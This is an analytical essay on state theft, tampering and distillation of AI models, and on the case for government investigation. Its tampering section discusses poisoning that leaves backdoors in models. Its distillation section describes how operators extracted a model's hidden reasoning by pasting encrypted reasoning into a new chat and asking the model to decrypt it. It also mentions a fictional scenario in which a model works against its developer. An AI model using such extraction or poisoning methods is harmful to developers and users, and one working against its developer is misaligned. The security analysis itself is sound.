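If someone copies a developer's weights, the developer still has the original, and the main sign of the theft is a large outgoing transfer of data. An intruder who reads users' conversations may leave only a few log entries, which those users can't see. If someone tampers with a model, the developer goes on trusting and selling it, and may use it to build the next one. Tampering also needs very little traffic. The 250 documents in the poisoning study come to less than two megabytes at four bytes a token. The absence of a large transfer is therefore evidence against a theft of weights but not against tampering.

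Changes to finished weights are the easiest to rule out. A program can compute a short fingerprint of the files, which changes if even one weight does. If the developer recorded the fingerprint somewhere the intruder couldn't reach, a match shows that nobody has altered the model since. It doesn't rule out poisoning during training, because the fingerprint would have been taken from a model that was already poisoned. The investigator therefore has to find out when the intruder first got in and treat every model trained after that as suspect, along with any model trained on their outputs.

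| What the intruder may have touched | Check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | Compare fingerprints | Poisoning before the developer recorded the fingerprint |
| Training data | Compare with an offline copy and have a model rate the differences | Poisoned examples that look harmless |
| Software and standing instructions | Rebuild from reviewed code on a clean machine and compare | Malicious changes that passed review |
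| Accounts and keys | Cancel those that nobody can explain | Stolen keys that look legitimate |
| Conversations | Read the access logs | Entries the intruder deleted |

An investigator who has the training data and the snapshots saved during training is much better placed than the defender in *ToxScreen*. But Hughes and colleagues warn that an attacker may have deleted the poisoned data, so the developer needs a copy the attacker can't reach. Judging by Lamerton and Roger's evidence, an outside investigator who is only allowed to question the model can't establish that it hasn't been tampered with.

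If doubts remain, the developer can go back to a snapshot from before the break-in and redo the training since then, which could cost tens of millions of dollars for a leading model. The developer would pay for this itself, while much of the harm from keeping a backdoored model would fall on its customers, so it has an incentive to stop looking for tampering too early.

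## How much a theft would change the balance between states

American officials often discuss the theft of an AI model as a matter of war and peace. Feith's testimony presents a hypothetical crisis over Taiwan in which China's army uses a stolen American model to find weak points in US military networks and knocks American forces in the Pacific offline. The House Homeland Security Committee's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026) describes a game in which members of Congress responded to simulated attacks on railways, ports and utilities, to explore what would follow if China obtained AI as capable as Mythos. Scenarios like these show what officials think could happen, but not how much stronger China would be with the stolen model than with the models it already has.

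Stealing a model shifts the balance of power by saving a state the time it would otherwise have waited for an equally good model from its own developers or from a public download. The gain is smaller if the state lacks the chips to run the copy, and it shrinks as the developer and others move on to better models.

### How many months a theft is worth

Epoch AI estimates that from January to late May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. If a developer releases a model on 1 January and a foreign state takes a month to copy the weights and get them running, the state has the model working by 1 February. At the average lag, an equally good open-weight model is free to download from 1 May. The theft has therefore given the state three months with a model that it could otherwise have used only as a customer, under the developer's filters.

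A single theft would improve the state's position only temporarily. If the state keeps its access and steals every new model, it stays about one month behind instead of four.

Four months may be too low an estimate of the lag. Epoch measured it by going back from each day to the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model, a method that favors the open model. If Epoch had required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag would have been six months. Epoch likens the average score gap of 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Epoch also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But *How far behind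 is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier.

The bigger uncertainty is about finished but unreleased models. Epoch measures its lag from a model's release, so a state that steals a model three months before release would gain those three months in addition to the lag.

| Model stolen | Open-weight lag after release | Stolen before release | Time to get it running | Gain |
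|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released, Epoch's average | 4 months | – | 1 month | 3 months |
| Released, Epoch's stricter test | 6 months | – | 1 month | 5 months |
| Unreleased, Epoch's average | 4 months | 3 months | 1 month | 6 months |
| Unreleased, if the true lag is twice Epoch's average | 8 months | 3 months | 1 month | 10 months |

Two of the months a thief gains by stealing an unreleased model come before its public release. During that time, companies can't use the model to find flaws in their own systems unless the developer has given them early access.

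The effect of a theft also depends on which state commits it. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Russia and North Korea have no developers near the frontier, but they can download Chinese models, so at present they would gain about as much from a theft as China would. This may be changing. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the offensive cyber abilities of recent models, and that Alibaba released its latest flagship model without the weights. China's commerce ministry has also drafted a ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Chinese agencies could presumably still obtain the full versions, but other governments would have less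 to download and therefore more reason to steal.

A three-month advantage could be decisive for a state that is about to attack someone's networks. It is worth much less to a state that wants a more productive economy, since most businesses take longer than three months to reorganise their work around a new model.

### How close China already is

Interconnects' *Kimi K3* reports that Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only the American models Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol. A state that can download it can have a very good model, though not the best, without stealing anything.

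In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published a joint report on Chinese models. The committees cite an American developer's finding that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. They warn that it is no longer safe to assume that China is six months behind in cyber capability. The finding also implies that by September a Chinese thief had much less to gain from stealing Mythos Preview than in April, when Anthropic was withholding the model and nobody could match it.

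Attackers already do damage with free models. The committees report that whoever broke into several South Korean banks in the autumn used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. But *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who sees China as more limited at the frontier and says this is why it is trying to win the market for cheap models.

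### Distillation campaigns

Distillation does not require a break-in, and the scale that American developers report has grown quickly. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) recounts that in February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, more than 13 million of them by MiniMax. In April the White House said in a memorandum, as Feith summarises it, that the government had information that foreign entities, principally in China, were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to distil American models on an industrial scale.

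In September Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Alibaba alone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports a peak of nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That is up to about 850 a day per account, far more than a person could type, though a business running software on Claude might well reach it. Anthropic also claimed that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude, some containing sensitive information, and had trained on Claude's answers.

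OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot concerns the reasoning that OpenAI's models write before they answer. OpenAI hides this text from customers because a rival could learn a lot from it. In one method described by Asianet Newsable, the operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation, pasted it into another and asked the model to decrypt and transcribe it. The campaign began on 1 July and surged later that month. OpenAI says the operators did not break its encryption, reach users' stored conversations or compromise a database. It could not tell whether the operators all belonged to one group, and attributed only a "core cluster" to people associated with Moonshot.

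Neither news report includes a reply from Alibaba or Moonshot. DeepSeek's researchers responded to an earlier version of the charge in the journal Nature in 2025, writing that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model would have included some AI-written text. Outsiders can't check the counts of exchanges, which come from American developers that compete with the companies they accuse and want the government's help.

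It is harder to establish how much the campaigns helped than how large they were. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into another model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, it would have collected over a trillion. Epoch's rough guess is that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing power. It doubts that this makes up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, which is about what Chinese developers face. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

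In the view of Interconnects, distillation played at most a small part in Kimi K3. If so, China's developers would stay close to their American rivals even if American companies blocked every fraudulent account used for distillation, and a theft of weights would add little. If distillation played a larger part, better defences against it would widen the American lead, and a state that could no longer copy the models through their answers would have a stronger motive to break in.

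### How far chips limit a thief

Feith says the best American chips are roughly five times as powerful as China's best. He also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Huawei may produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. That estimate covers one company's production in one year, so it understates China's total capacity. A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, cited by Just Security, put the American share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74 per cent and China's at 14 per cent, nearly a fifth of the American figure.

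China gets much of its computing power for AI from abroad. A senior American official said in February that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026) reports a congressional commission's finding that Chinese companies have also used Nvidia chips remotely in countries such as Malaysia. The Commerce Department issued a rule in November to stop this.

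The supply of chips limits the economic gain from a theft more than the military gain. Stealing a model does not give a state more chips to run it on. China's servers already run Chinese models, so if the government gave businesses a stolen one, it would mostly be replacing a good model with a somewhat better one. It also could not sell the stolen model openly abroad without raising questions about where it came from.

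Running a hundred copies of the model with 1.05 trillion parameters for a cyber unit would take 1,600 H200 chips, which would cost $56 million at roughly $35,000 each. Each copy can work on many requests at once. Even a state with very few advanced chips could spare that many. A shortage of chips would limit the state later, when it tried to train a successor. AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on experiments, and stolen weights don't replace those.

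### What weights carry that outputs don't

A thief who copies a model's weights gets all of its capability, whereas distillation loses some, and loses more the smaller the new model is. Epoch compares R1 with versions of Alibaba's Qwen models trained on R1's outputs. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, R1 answered 71.5 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 62.1 per cent for the distilled model with 32 billion parameters and 49.1 per cent for the one with 7 billion.

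Outputs alone are also not enough, according to Epoch, because models learn to reason across many kinds of task mainly by trial and error in practice environments. A developer that distils another model still has to build these environments and do much of that training itself. A thief who takes the model gets the results of that training without having to repeat it.

A developer can also prevent distillation by keeping its best models to itself or selected customers, since nobody can collect answers from a model they can't reach, but this doesn't prevent theft of the weights. If developers withhold more of their dangerous models, the gap between what foreign states can copy through distillation and what they could steal will grow.

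The example with the months also assumes that a model doesn't help to make its successor. Frontier companies already use their models to speed up their own research. Epoch calls the benefit "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expects that to change within a few years. A thief would then gain faster research as well as a better model, so the advantage might last even after an open-weight model caught up with the stolen one. The thief would still need chips to run the experiments that the stolen model proposed. A theft would probably shift power most in this case, but there is hardly any evidence yet about how it would go.

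### Chinese military tenders

A stolen American model would have to run somewhere that the United States couldn't see it. The House committees' report shows that China's military has been planning networks of this kind for ordinary commercial models. Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises the purchasing records:

| Date | What the military sought |
|---|---|
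| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network, with the option to adapt them |
| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" that could run Qwen and DeepSeek |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on an internal network without internet access, to develop software and AI agents |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen, running locally, to help with medical records and clinical decisions |
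| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek for a cyber range, to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" |

A cyber range is a training ground, and the committees did not identify any live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek. The records describe what the military wanted to buy, which isn't always what it got. They don't mention stolen American models. They also don't show that the Chinese developers did anything for the military, since anyone can download and install an open-weight model without asking its developer.

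The committees separately report that people associated with a cyber intelligence bureau of the People's Liberation Army visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the bureau and the company, but they do not say what the visitors discussed.

According to Just Security, the Jamestown Foundation has also found dozens of military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. Together, the records make it very likely that China's military could put a stolen model to use quickly, because it already does this with free ones. They also suggest that the military finds free models good enough for much of what it wants.

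### Less room for caution

A lead gives a developer time to be careful. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest foreign rival and has just finished a model that behaves oddly in tests. It can spend three months finding out why and still release the model three months before the rival has an equal. If the rival's government steals the model on the day it is finished, the developer loses that lead. The government can use its copy at once, without fixing the odd behaviour, and would then be the only one using the model while the developer tests it.

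The thief may also know less about the danger, and may not have noticed that anything was wrong unless he took the test results as well as the weights.

Suspicion of a theft can have the same effect as a real one. A developer's board that believes China already has its unreleased model will see little point in holding the model back, even if it is wrong.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race in which each team can go faster by taking less care over safety, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. When the teams know one another's positions, the leader can be only as careful as its lead over the runner-up allows. They also found that the danger rises as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities. In this model, spying therefore increases the danger even if the spy copies nothing. But they assumed that the winner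 takes everything, so the model exaggerates the pressure in a race where coming second is tolerable.

In the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), China steals an American company's model early in 2027. Months later the company finds signs that a newer model is working against it, and the people who must decide whether to slow down know that China is only about two months behind. The scenario is fictional, but Kokotajlo and colleagues included the theft and the narrow lead because they thought both were plausible.

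Fear of theft can also slow a developer down. A company that doubts it can protect a very capable model may put off training it until its security improves, and it has less reason to work for a lead that rivals can copy. But a company that waits loses customers immediately, while most of the benefit of waiting goes to others, so a company under competitive pressure seems more likely to hurry.

### Deterrence by mutual sabotage

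*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, draws a much more hopeful conclusion from the fact that states can get into each other's AI projects. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was head of the data company Scale AI at the time.

Hendrycks and colleagues start from the premise that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. The rival would either use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it, and either outcome would threaten the other powers' survival. A power that saw this coming could first spy on the project, then have hackers or insiders sabotage the training, then launch cyberattacks on the data centre's power or cooling, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. If every power knows that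 the others can do this, a bid for dominance will probably fail, so none has much reason to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

If Hendrycks and colleagues are right about mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), state intrusions have a use. A Chinese spy who reads an American developer's internal messages and finds no secret bid for AI dominance can reassure his government, which might be alarmed if it couldn't see inside the developer at all. But deterrence requires only that rivals can observe a project and damage it, and an intruder who can do both can often copy the model too. MAIM therefore doesn't remove the reasons to keep intruders out. Hendrycks and colleagues also want model weights secured, above all against terrorists and rogue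 states.

Critics doubt that the threat would work, because nobody has agreed on what a dash for superintelligence looks like, whereas a nuclear explosion is easy to recognise. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that spies who count chips and data centres can miss an advance in algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 surprised many observers even though it was a public product. A state may miss a real dash until it is too late to act, or see a dash where there is none and attack for no reason.

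Peter Wildeford's *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) adds that sabotage may fail or only cause a delay, because a developer can restart a spoiled training run from an earlier snapshot and spread its work over many sites. MAIM also requires a government to strike first, based on intelligence about what a possibly nuclear-armed rival is about to achieve. Under mutual assured destruction, the threat is to retaliate after an attack, so a government can wait until it is sure.

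Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), partly by arguing that the alternatives are worse. Even if MAIM can prevent a dash for superintelligence, it offers little protection against the thefts that seem most likely. No government will threaten to bomb a data centre because a foreign cyber unit is secretly running a copied model that everyone else will be able to match in six months.

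## The argument for government investigation, premise by premise

A government that suspects a theft can do something much less drastic than threaten a rival's data centre. It can find out what happened. Several witnesses who testified to Congress in 2026 wanted American agencies to do more to protect AI developers from spies, and investigation was part of what they had in mind. Put in order, the reasoning goes like this:

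1. What AI developers hold matters to national security.
2. Much of the harm from a state intrusion falls on people other than the developer.
3. Developers therefore have too little reason to look hard for intruders, report them or share what they learn.
4. A private company cannot match a state adversary or establish who it was.
5. A government can do what a company cannot: compare victims, use intelligence sources, compel evidence, arrest people, impose sanctions and warn others.

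Governments should therefore investigate state intrusions into developers' networks, provided that the benefits exceed the costs.

The case for government investigation doesn't depend on every premise. Even a developer that reports everything can't arrest anyone, so someone who sees no problem with developers' incentives may still want the government to investigate. If nothing a developer held mattered to national security, the police could still investigate a break-in as they would at any other company, but counterintelligence agencies would have little reason to join them.

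### Premise 1: what developers hold matters to national security

Officials often compare AI with nuclear weapons, as one did after the Cathedral test. Feith told the House Intelligence Committee that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only as long as Soviet spies took to penetrate the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The monopoly actually lasted years longer. The physicist Klaus Fuchs described the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence in June 1945, before the Americans had tested it, but the Soviet Union did not test its own until August 1949, largely because it first had to find uranium and build reactors. The historian David Holloway estimated that without spies the Soviets would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952.

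In one respect, the comparison understates the danger of an AI theft. Someone who steals model weights can run them on a couple of servers without first building an industry. The theft is also harder to notice from a distance. An American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the Soviet test within a week. A stolen model running in a foreign data centre leaves no such trace in the air, so the developer's own logs may be the only place to discover the theft.

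In other respects the comparison overstates the danger. Unlike the bomb, a leading AI model has free, downloadable counterparts within a few months, and a stolen model can't destroy a city. Developers also sell access to their models to millions of people, so a government can't restrict the technology as it did the bomb without destroying the business that funds it.

The premise requires only that some of what developers hold could seriously harm people outside the company. Testing provides better evidence for this than the comparison with the bomb does. OpenAI decided that Astra had reached its Critical level for cyber capability, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A sceptic can fairly object that "national security" stretches to cover anything valuable, and that officials invoke the bomb when they lack a better argument.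 That objection applies to the comparison but not to the premise, so an advocate of investigation could drop the comparison without weakening the case.

The Manhattan Project also belonged to the government, so protecting it from spies was clearly the government's job. With private companies, somebody has to decide when that becomes true. Feith proposes a "counterintelligence threshold", which a company crosses when it has technology that Chinese intelligence has every reason to acquire. A start-up can cross it in six months. Feith says the US government has no systematic way of noticing, and too often finds out because the company wins a defence contract or suffers an intrusion.

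Under his plan, a company that crosses the threshold would be offered help, such as threat intelligence, a named contact and a voluntary security assessment. It would face stronger obligations only if it received classified information, sensitive contracts or other government access. So crossing the threshold does not by itself justify a compulsory investigation, and a developer without such ties could decline the help.

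Feith has in mind young companies in fields such as fusion and quantum computing, and he treats the leading AI developers as already strategic. He doesn't say what the "identifiable thresholds" would be. For an AI developer, a test result could be one, since OpenAI's announcement about Astra was public and dated. The idea works less well for suppliers. Discourse, which hosted OpenAI's forum, has no strategic technology, but the route into OpenAI's code began there. If agencies investigated break-ins only at companies that had crossed the threshold, they would miss the places where intruders have been getting in.

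### Premise 2: much of the harm falls on others

Politicians often describe what China might gain from stealing AI as a loss to the developer. Feith, for example, speaks of the returns on hundreds of billions of dollars of American investment. If that were the main harm, this premise would be false, because the investors would bear most of the loss and would have every reason to pay for good security. Anthropic's security chief did not have to be ordered to protect the file that holds the weights. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, testimony to the House Select Committee on China, quotes him as saying in 2023 that he spent "almost half of my time" thinking about it.

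The Ding case is mostly of this kind. According to Mahmood, Ding, a former Google engineer, stole documents about how the company runs its AI data centres, and told a Chinese chat group that they only needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. Google was the direct victim. Whether anyone else is harmed depends on what Chinese companies or the Chinese army do with better data centres.

Other intrusions harm outsiders much more directly, as when someone steals reports of unfixed flaws, reads users' conversations or tampers with a model. Heath Mullins, an executive at the security company ExtraHop, says so many organisations have built their work around a handful of AI providers that one breach becomes a supply-chain problem for everyone downstream (TRT Haber, *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi*).

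The premise therefore holds for unfixed flaws, users' data and tampering, and for weights when the stolen model can be used for attacks. It is much weaker for training methods.

### Premise 3: developers have too little reason to look, report and share

Suppose a developer finds signs of an intruder in its chat system. (All figures here are invented.) It thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the intruder copied reports of unfixed flaws in other companies' software. It can change the passwords for $1 million and tell nobody, or it can spend $4 million on a proper investigation and warn the government and the software's makers. If it investigates and warns them, the news gets out and it loses $8 million in sales. If the intruder did copy the reports and nobody gives a warning, the developer eventually loses $30 million and everyone else loses $400 million. A warning cuts those losses to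 $10 million and $100 million.

| Expected cost | Developer | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | $7 million | $80 million | $87 million |
| Investigate and report | $14 million | $20 million | $34 million |

The developer's cost of silence, for instance, is $1 million for passwords plus 20 per cent of $30 million. Silence saves the developer $7 million but costs everyone else an extra $60 million. This result depends on the harm to others being large. If that harm were a tenth as large, silence would also be slightly cheaper overall, and the developer would be right to say nothing.

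Defenders of the companies reply that poor security is already bad for business. Customers leave, investors ask questions, and a cover-up that comes out costs more than the break-in did. If exposure would cost the silent developer in the example another $50 million, it would do better to report if it thought the chance of exposure was above 14 per cent. That threshold is low, and it did eventually become public that OpenAI had not told the FBI about its 2023 breach.

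But concern about reputation can also discourage reporting. Reporting costs the developer $14 million, of which $8 million is sales lost because customers punish it for having been broken into. If customers forgave companies that reported honestly, reporting would cost $6 million, $1 million less than silence, and the developer would report without being forced to. If customers can't tell a careless company from an unlucky one that reported its break-in, both will learn to keep quiet.

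The threat of exposure does even less to make a developer look for intruders in the first place. A company risks a scandal if it finds a spy and hides the discovery, but if it never investigates, it can truthfully say that it has no evidence of a theft.

Developers pay outsiders such as Hacktron to find security holes, which is good evidence that they care about their defences. But a bug bounty doesn't pay for finding out who used a hole before it was closed. That investigation is slow, and much of the benefit goes to people whose data or software the intruder reached, whereas closing the hole takes little effort and mainly protects the developer.

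Investors' influence is hard to judge from the Cathedral case. News of the break-in came hours after Anthropic filed for what TRT Haber says could be the largest stock market listing in history. Anthropic had told customers, regulators and federal officials, as defenders of market discipline would predict. But Cathedral also knew about the break-in and had strong commercial reasons to talk about it, so Anthropic could hardly have kept it secret. The case is therefore little evidence of what a developer would do if it alone knew about a break-in.

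Employees could partly make up for this by going to the government themselves. Mahmood says some security researchers at leading developers complain that their employers discourage them from telling policymakers about serious vulnerabilities, and that severance and non-disclosure agreements keep others quiet. He wants Congress to protect those who speak up. The news reports he cites date from 2024 and are mostly about the risks of AI in general, so they are weak evidence of what happens after a break-in today.

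The premise is convincing for reporting and sharing, but less so as a claim that developers neglect to protect their weights, the asset they would least want to lose.

### Premise 4: a company cannot match a state or identify it

Feith testified in September that developers face states "with capabilities and intelligence that no private company can match". Two witnesses had made similar points to the House Intelligence Committee on 21 July. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be "looking at frontier model companies", according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said that the range of counterintelligence targets had widened, especially to private companies.

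In June, David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the House Select Committee on China that the ministry has greatly expanded and targets corporations, professors and researchers. Small Wars Journal's *China’s Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States* (2026) summarises his testimony.

The witnesses know how intelligence services work, and their view that China wants American AI is plausible, but they offered little evidence about particular break-ins. Feith's examples from AI developers are Ding, who was an insider, and distillation. Mahmood comes closest by citing a Chinese espionage group that sent deceptive, highly personalised emails to OpenAI's employees. OpenAI reported in October 2024 that its security controls kept the emails out of employees' work accounts and that other companies helped identify the attempt.

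If a company can't keep a state out of its network, the obvious remedy is help with its defences. Mahmood, for example, wants the National Security Agency to stage mock attacks on developers that volunteer. That is a reason for the government to get involved, but not to investigate.

The claim that a company can't establish who attacked it bears more directly on investigation, but as stated it is too strong. Private firms regularly attribute intrusions. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant traced years of break-ins to a unit of the Chinese army and identified the unit's building in Shanghai. Another security company, FireEye, uncovered the SolarWinds campaign. In 2026 Proofpoint linked the false Anthropic employee to China.

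But a more accurate premise would be that a company can often tell which group attacked it, though it can seldom prove who the group was working for. In Stan's article, the headline description of the group Proofpoint found is "China-aligned", and a group can be aligned with a government without taking orders from it. A security company can study malware and servers, but it usually can't read the group's messages to its paymaster, get a judge to order a bank to hand over records, or recruit an insider. Fifteen months after Mandiant's report, American prosecutors charged five officers of the unit by name.

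### Premise 5: a government can do what a company cannot

Comparing victims is the most useful of these powers. In 1998 and 1999 an FBI-led task force investigated a series of break-ins, known as Moonlight Maze, at military bases, NASA, the Department of Energy and several universities. The intruders moved from one compromised computer to the next, so each victim saw at most some odd logins from an organisation it had no connection with. One of these computers was a company's server in London. Its administrator worked with the Metropolitan Police and the FBI, leaving it running for months and recording everything the intruders did. Investigators could then see where the intruders went next, which even a university with excellent staff could not have worked out from its own logs.

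The task force suspected Russia, but the United States never charged anyone. The investigation was still worthwhile, because the victims learned from it that the intrusions were part of a larger campaign.

Governments also learn of breaches that the victims have not noticed. The Washington Post reported that federal agents told more than 3,000 American companies in 2013 that they had been hacked.

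More recently, in September 2026, three American agencies brought together accounts of distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, models from four rival companies, as eSecurity Planet reports. They added less than the Moonlight Maze investigators did, because developers had already published some of the accusations. In November the FBI, in a warning about the AI tool ARTEX, connected the theft of about 67,000 people's data from South Korean financial institutions with a break-in at a backup service that opened the way to more than 2,250 of its customers' accounts. International Business Times UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026) gives these figures. The attackers used the same tool, but anyone can download it, so they were not necessarily the same people. Some of them gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target, so a warning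 that takes agencies weeks to approve is of little use.

A security company with thousands of customers can also compare intrusions across victims, as CrowdStrike does. But such a company sees only its own customers, and a developer that wants to keep an intrusion secret can decline to hire it or make it sign a confidentiality agreement.

Most state hackers are unlikely to be arrested, but the power to arrest occasionally works even against people based in China. In 2017 the FBI told GE Aviation that a Chinese intelligence officer, Xu Yanjun, was cultivating one of its engineers. The company helped to lure him to Belgium, where police arrested him, and an American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison. He returned to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024. Legis1 (2026), which follows Congress, reports that the FBI announced 113 arrests of foreign spies in July 2026 and a 53 per cent rise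 in counterintelligence arrests, but it doesn't say how many of the arrests involved hacking.

Using intelligence sources can make it harder to arrest people, because prosecutors can't show a jury an intercepted message without exposing the source. Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, wants to remove unnecessary barriers between intelligence collection and law enforcement. In his July opening statement, published in the committee's *Chairman Crawford, Rep. Stefanik Open Full Committee Hearing* (2026), he added that this must come with "rigorous oversight" and respect for civil liberties.

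The most serious doubt about this premise is whether the agencies are good at this work, and much of the evidence that they aren't comes from people who want them to do more of it. H.R. McMaster, Trump's former national security adviser, told the July hearing that counterterrorism had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese spies in American companies. Defense One notes that the White House has ordered agencies to help protect American AI but has not set up a counterintelligence framework for it like the one it created for quantum computing. In September Crawford himself, in a statement published by the House Intelligence Committee, blamed a decentralised system in which "parochial agency interests" determine strategy. A year earlier, the committee's *U.S. Counterintelligence Reform Cannot Wait* (2025) had collected experts' complaints about years of ignored recommendations, though the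 committee was promoting its own reform bill at the time and had no reason to seek out experts with a more favourable view.

The agencies also have trouble keeping secrets. Khaleej Times' *FBI's criminal information database hacked, CNN reports* (2026) reports that the FBI was investigating a suspected breach of the national database that police forces use to share criminal records, two months after an extortion group got into its jobs website. The CIA's open-source system was breached in the same month. A developer might reasonably ask why it should give its incident reports to agencies that can't protect their own data. Darrell Issa, who chairs a House subcommittee on intellectual property, made a related point about AI transparency rules in the House Judiciary Committee's *Protecting Our Edge* (2025). He said that a court order to keep disclosed secrets confidential is "just a promise",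 and one that people have not historically kept.

These failures are a strong argument against letting agencies build up a large collection of developers' secrets, but a weaker one against investigating. An investigator can read logs at the developer's office and take away only the addresses and malware that other companies need for protection. Although the FBI can't secure its jobs website, it can get a search warrant, which a developer can't. Buchanan told the committee that AI allows new kinds of analysis for detecting human spies. If he is right, the agencies will also need the developers' help, which gives both sides a reason to cooperate.

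### Five purposes of an investigation

People who call for an investigation may want it to punish the intruders, remove them from the network, assess the damage, warn others or learn lessons. These goals need different evidence, and the argument supports some of them much better than others.

Punishment requires the most evidence about who was responsible, since a prosecutor has to prove who broke in and even sanctions have to name someone. Removing the intruder requires a complete list of the ways they can get in, but not their identity. The developer and the specialists it hires can usually do this faster than any government agency, though they may want government help if the intruder keeps coming back.

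To assess the damage, investigators have to find out which files the intruder opened and, if possible, who has them now. A developer can identify the files, but only an intelligence service is likely to learn who has them. An agency needs only the technical traces to issue a warning, so it can send one on the first day, before anybody knows which country is responsible.

Someone has to draw lessons from an intrusion, though not immediately. Feith says that in the Ding case it matters not just whether Google's engineer was caught but also what government and industry learned from it, "and what changed". A trial doesn't establish either of those things, because its purpose is to decide whether one man is guilty.

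The purposes can conflict. The Moonlight Maze investigators left the London server running to watch the intruders, which did little harm to the company that owned it. But if investigators asked an AI developer to leave an intruder in its Slack for six months, the intruder would spend that time stealing. Prosecutors also like to withhold evidence until trial, but other companies need it immediately. An agency that doesn't decide early which purpose comes first will probably favour the one that gets its staff promoted, which at the FBI may well be making arrests.

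The case for government investigation is strongest for issuing warnings and for the part of a damage assessment done outside the developer's network. Both mainly benefit outsiders, and a developer can't do either alone. An investigation meant only to punish hackers in Beijing would be much harder to justify.

### Whether suspicion is enough

If investigators had to know that a state was responsible before starting, they would hardly ever start, since that is part of what they are trying to find out. So some investigations have to begin with a suspicion, though some suspicions are much better founded than others.

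Mahmood told the Select Committee that insiders believe states regularly steal the weights of leading models. His source is a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which also reports a joke among one developer's researchers that their employer should call itself the leading Chinese AI lab. Insiders know their companies' defences better than outsiders do, but they may be repeating each other. Neither the belief nor the joke refers to a particular date, server or file, so an investigator would have nothing specific to check first.

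At the Select Committee's June hearing, John Yang of the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice asked that policy rest on "specific, articulable evidence of conduct, not ancestry", in Small Wars Journal's summary. Some of Mahmood's reasoning would fail that test. He notes that about 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions took their first degree in China, and argues that Chinese law leaves Chinese citizens little choice but to help China's spies. That might be a reason to protect staff from pressure by a foreign government, but it is not evidence of what any particular engineer has done. An investigator could rely instead on conduct such as a large upload to a private account or an undisclosed second job, both of which Ding's prosecutors alleged.

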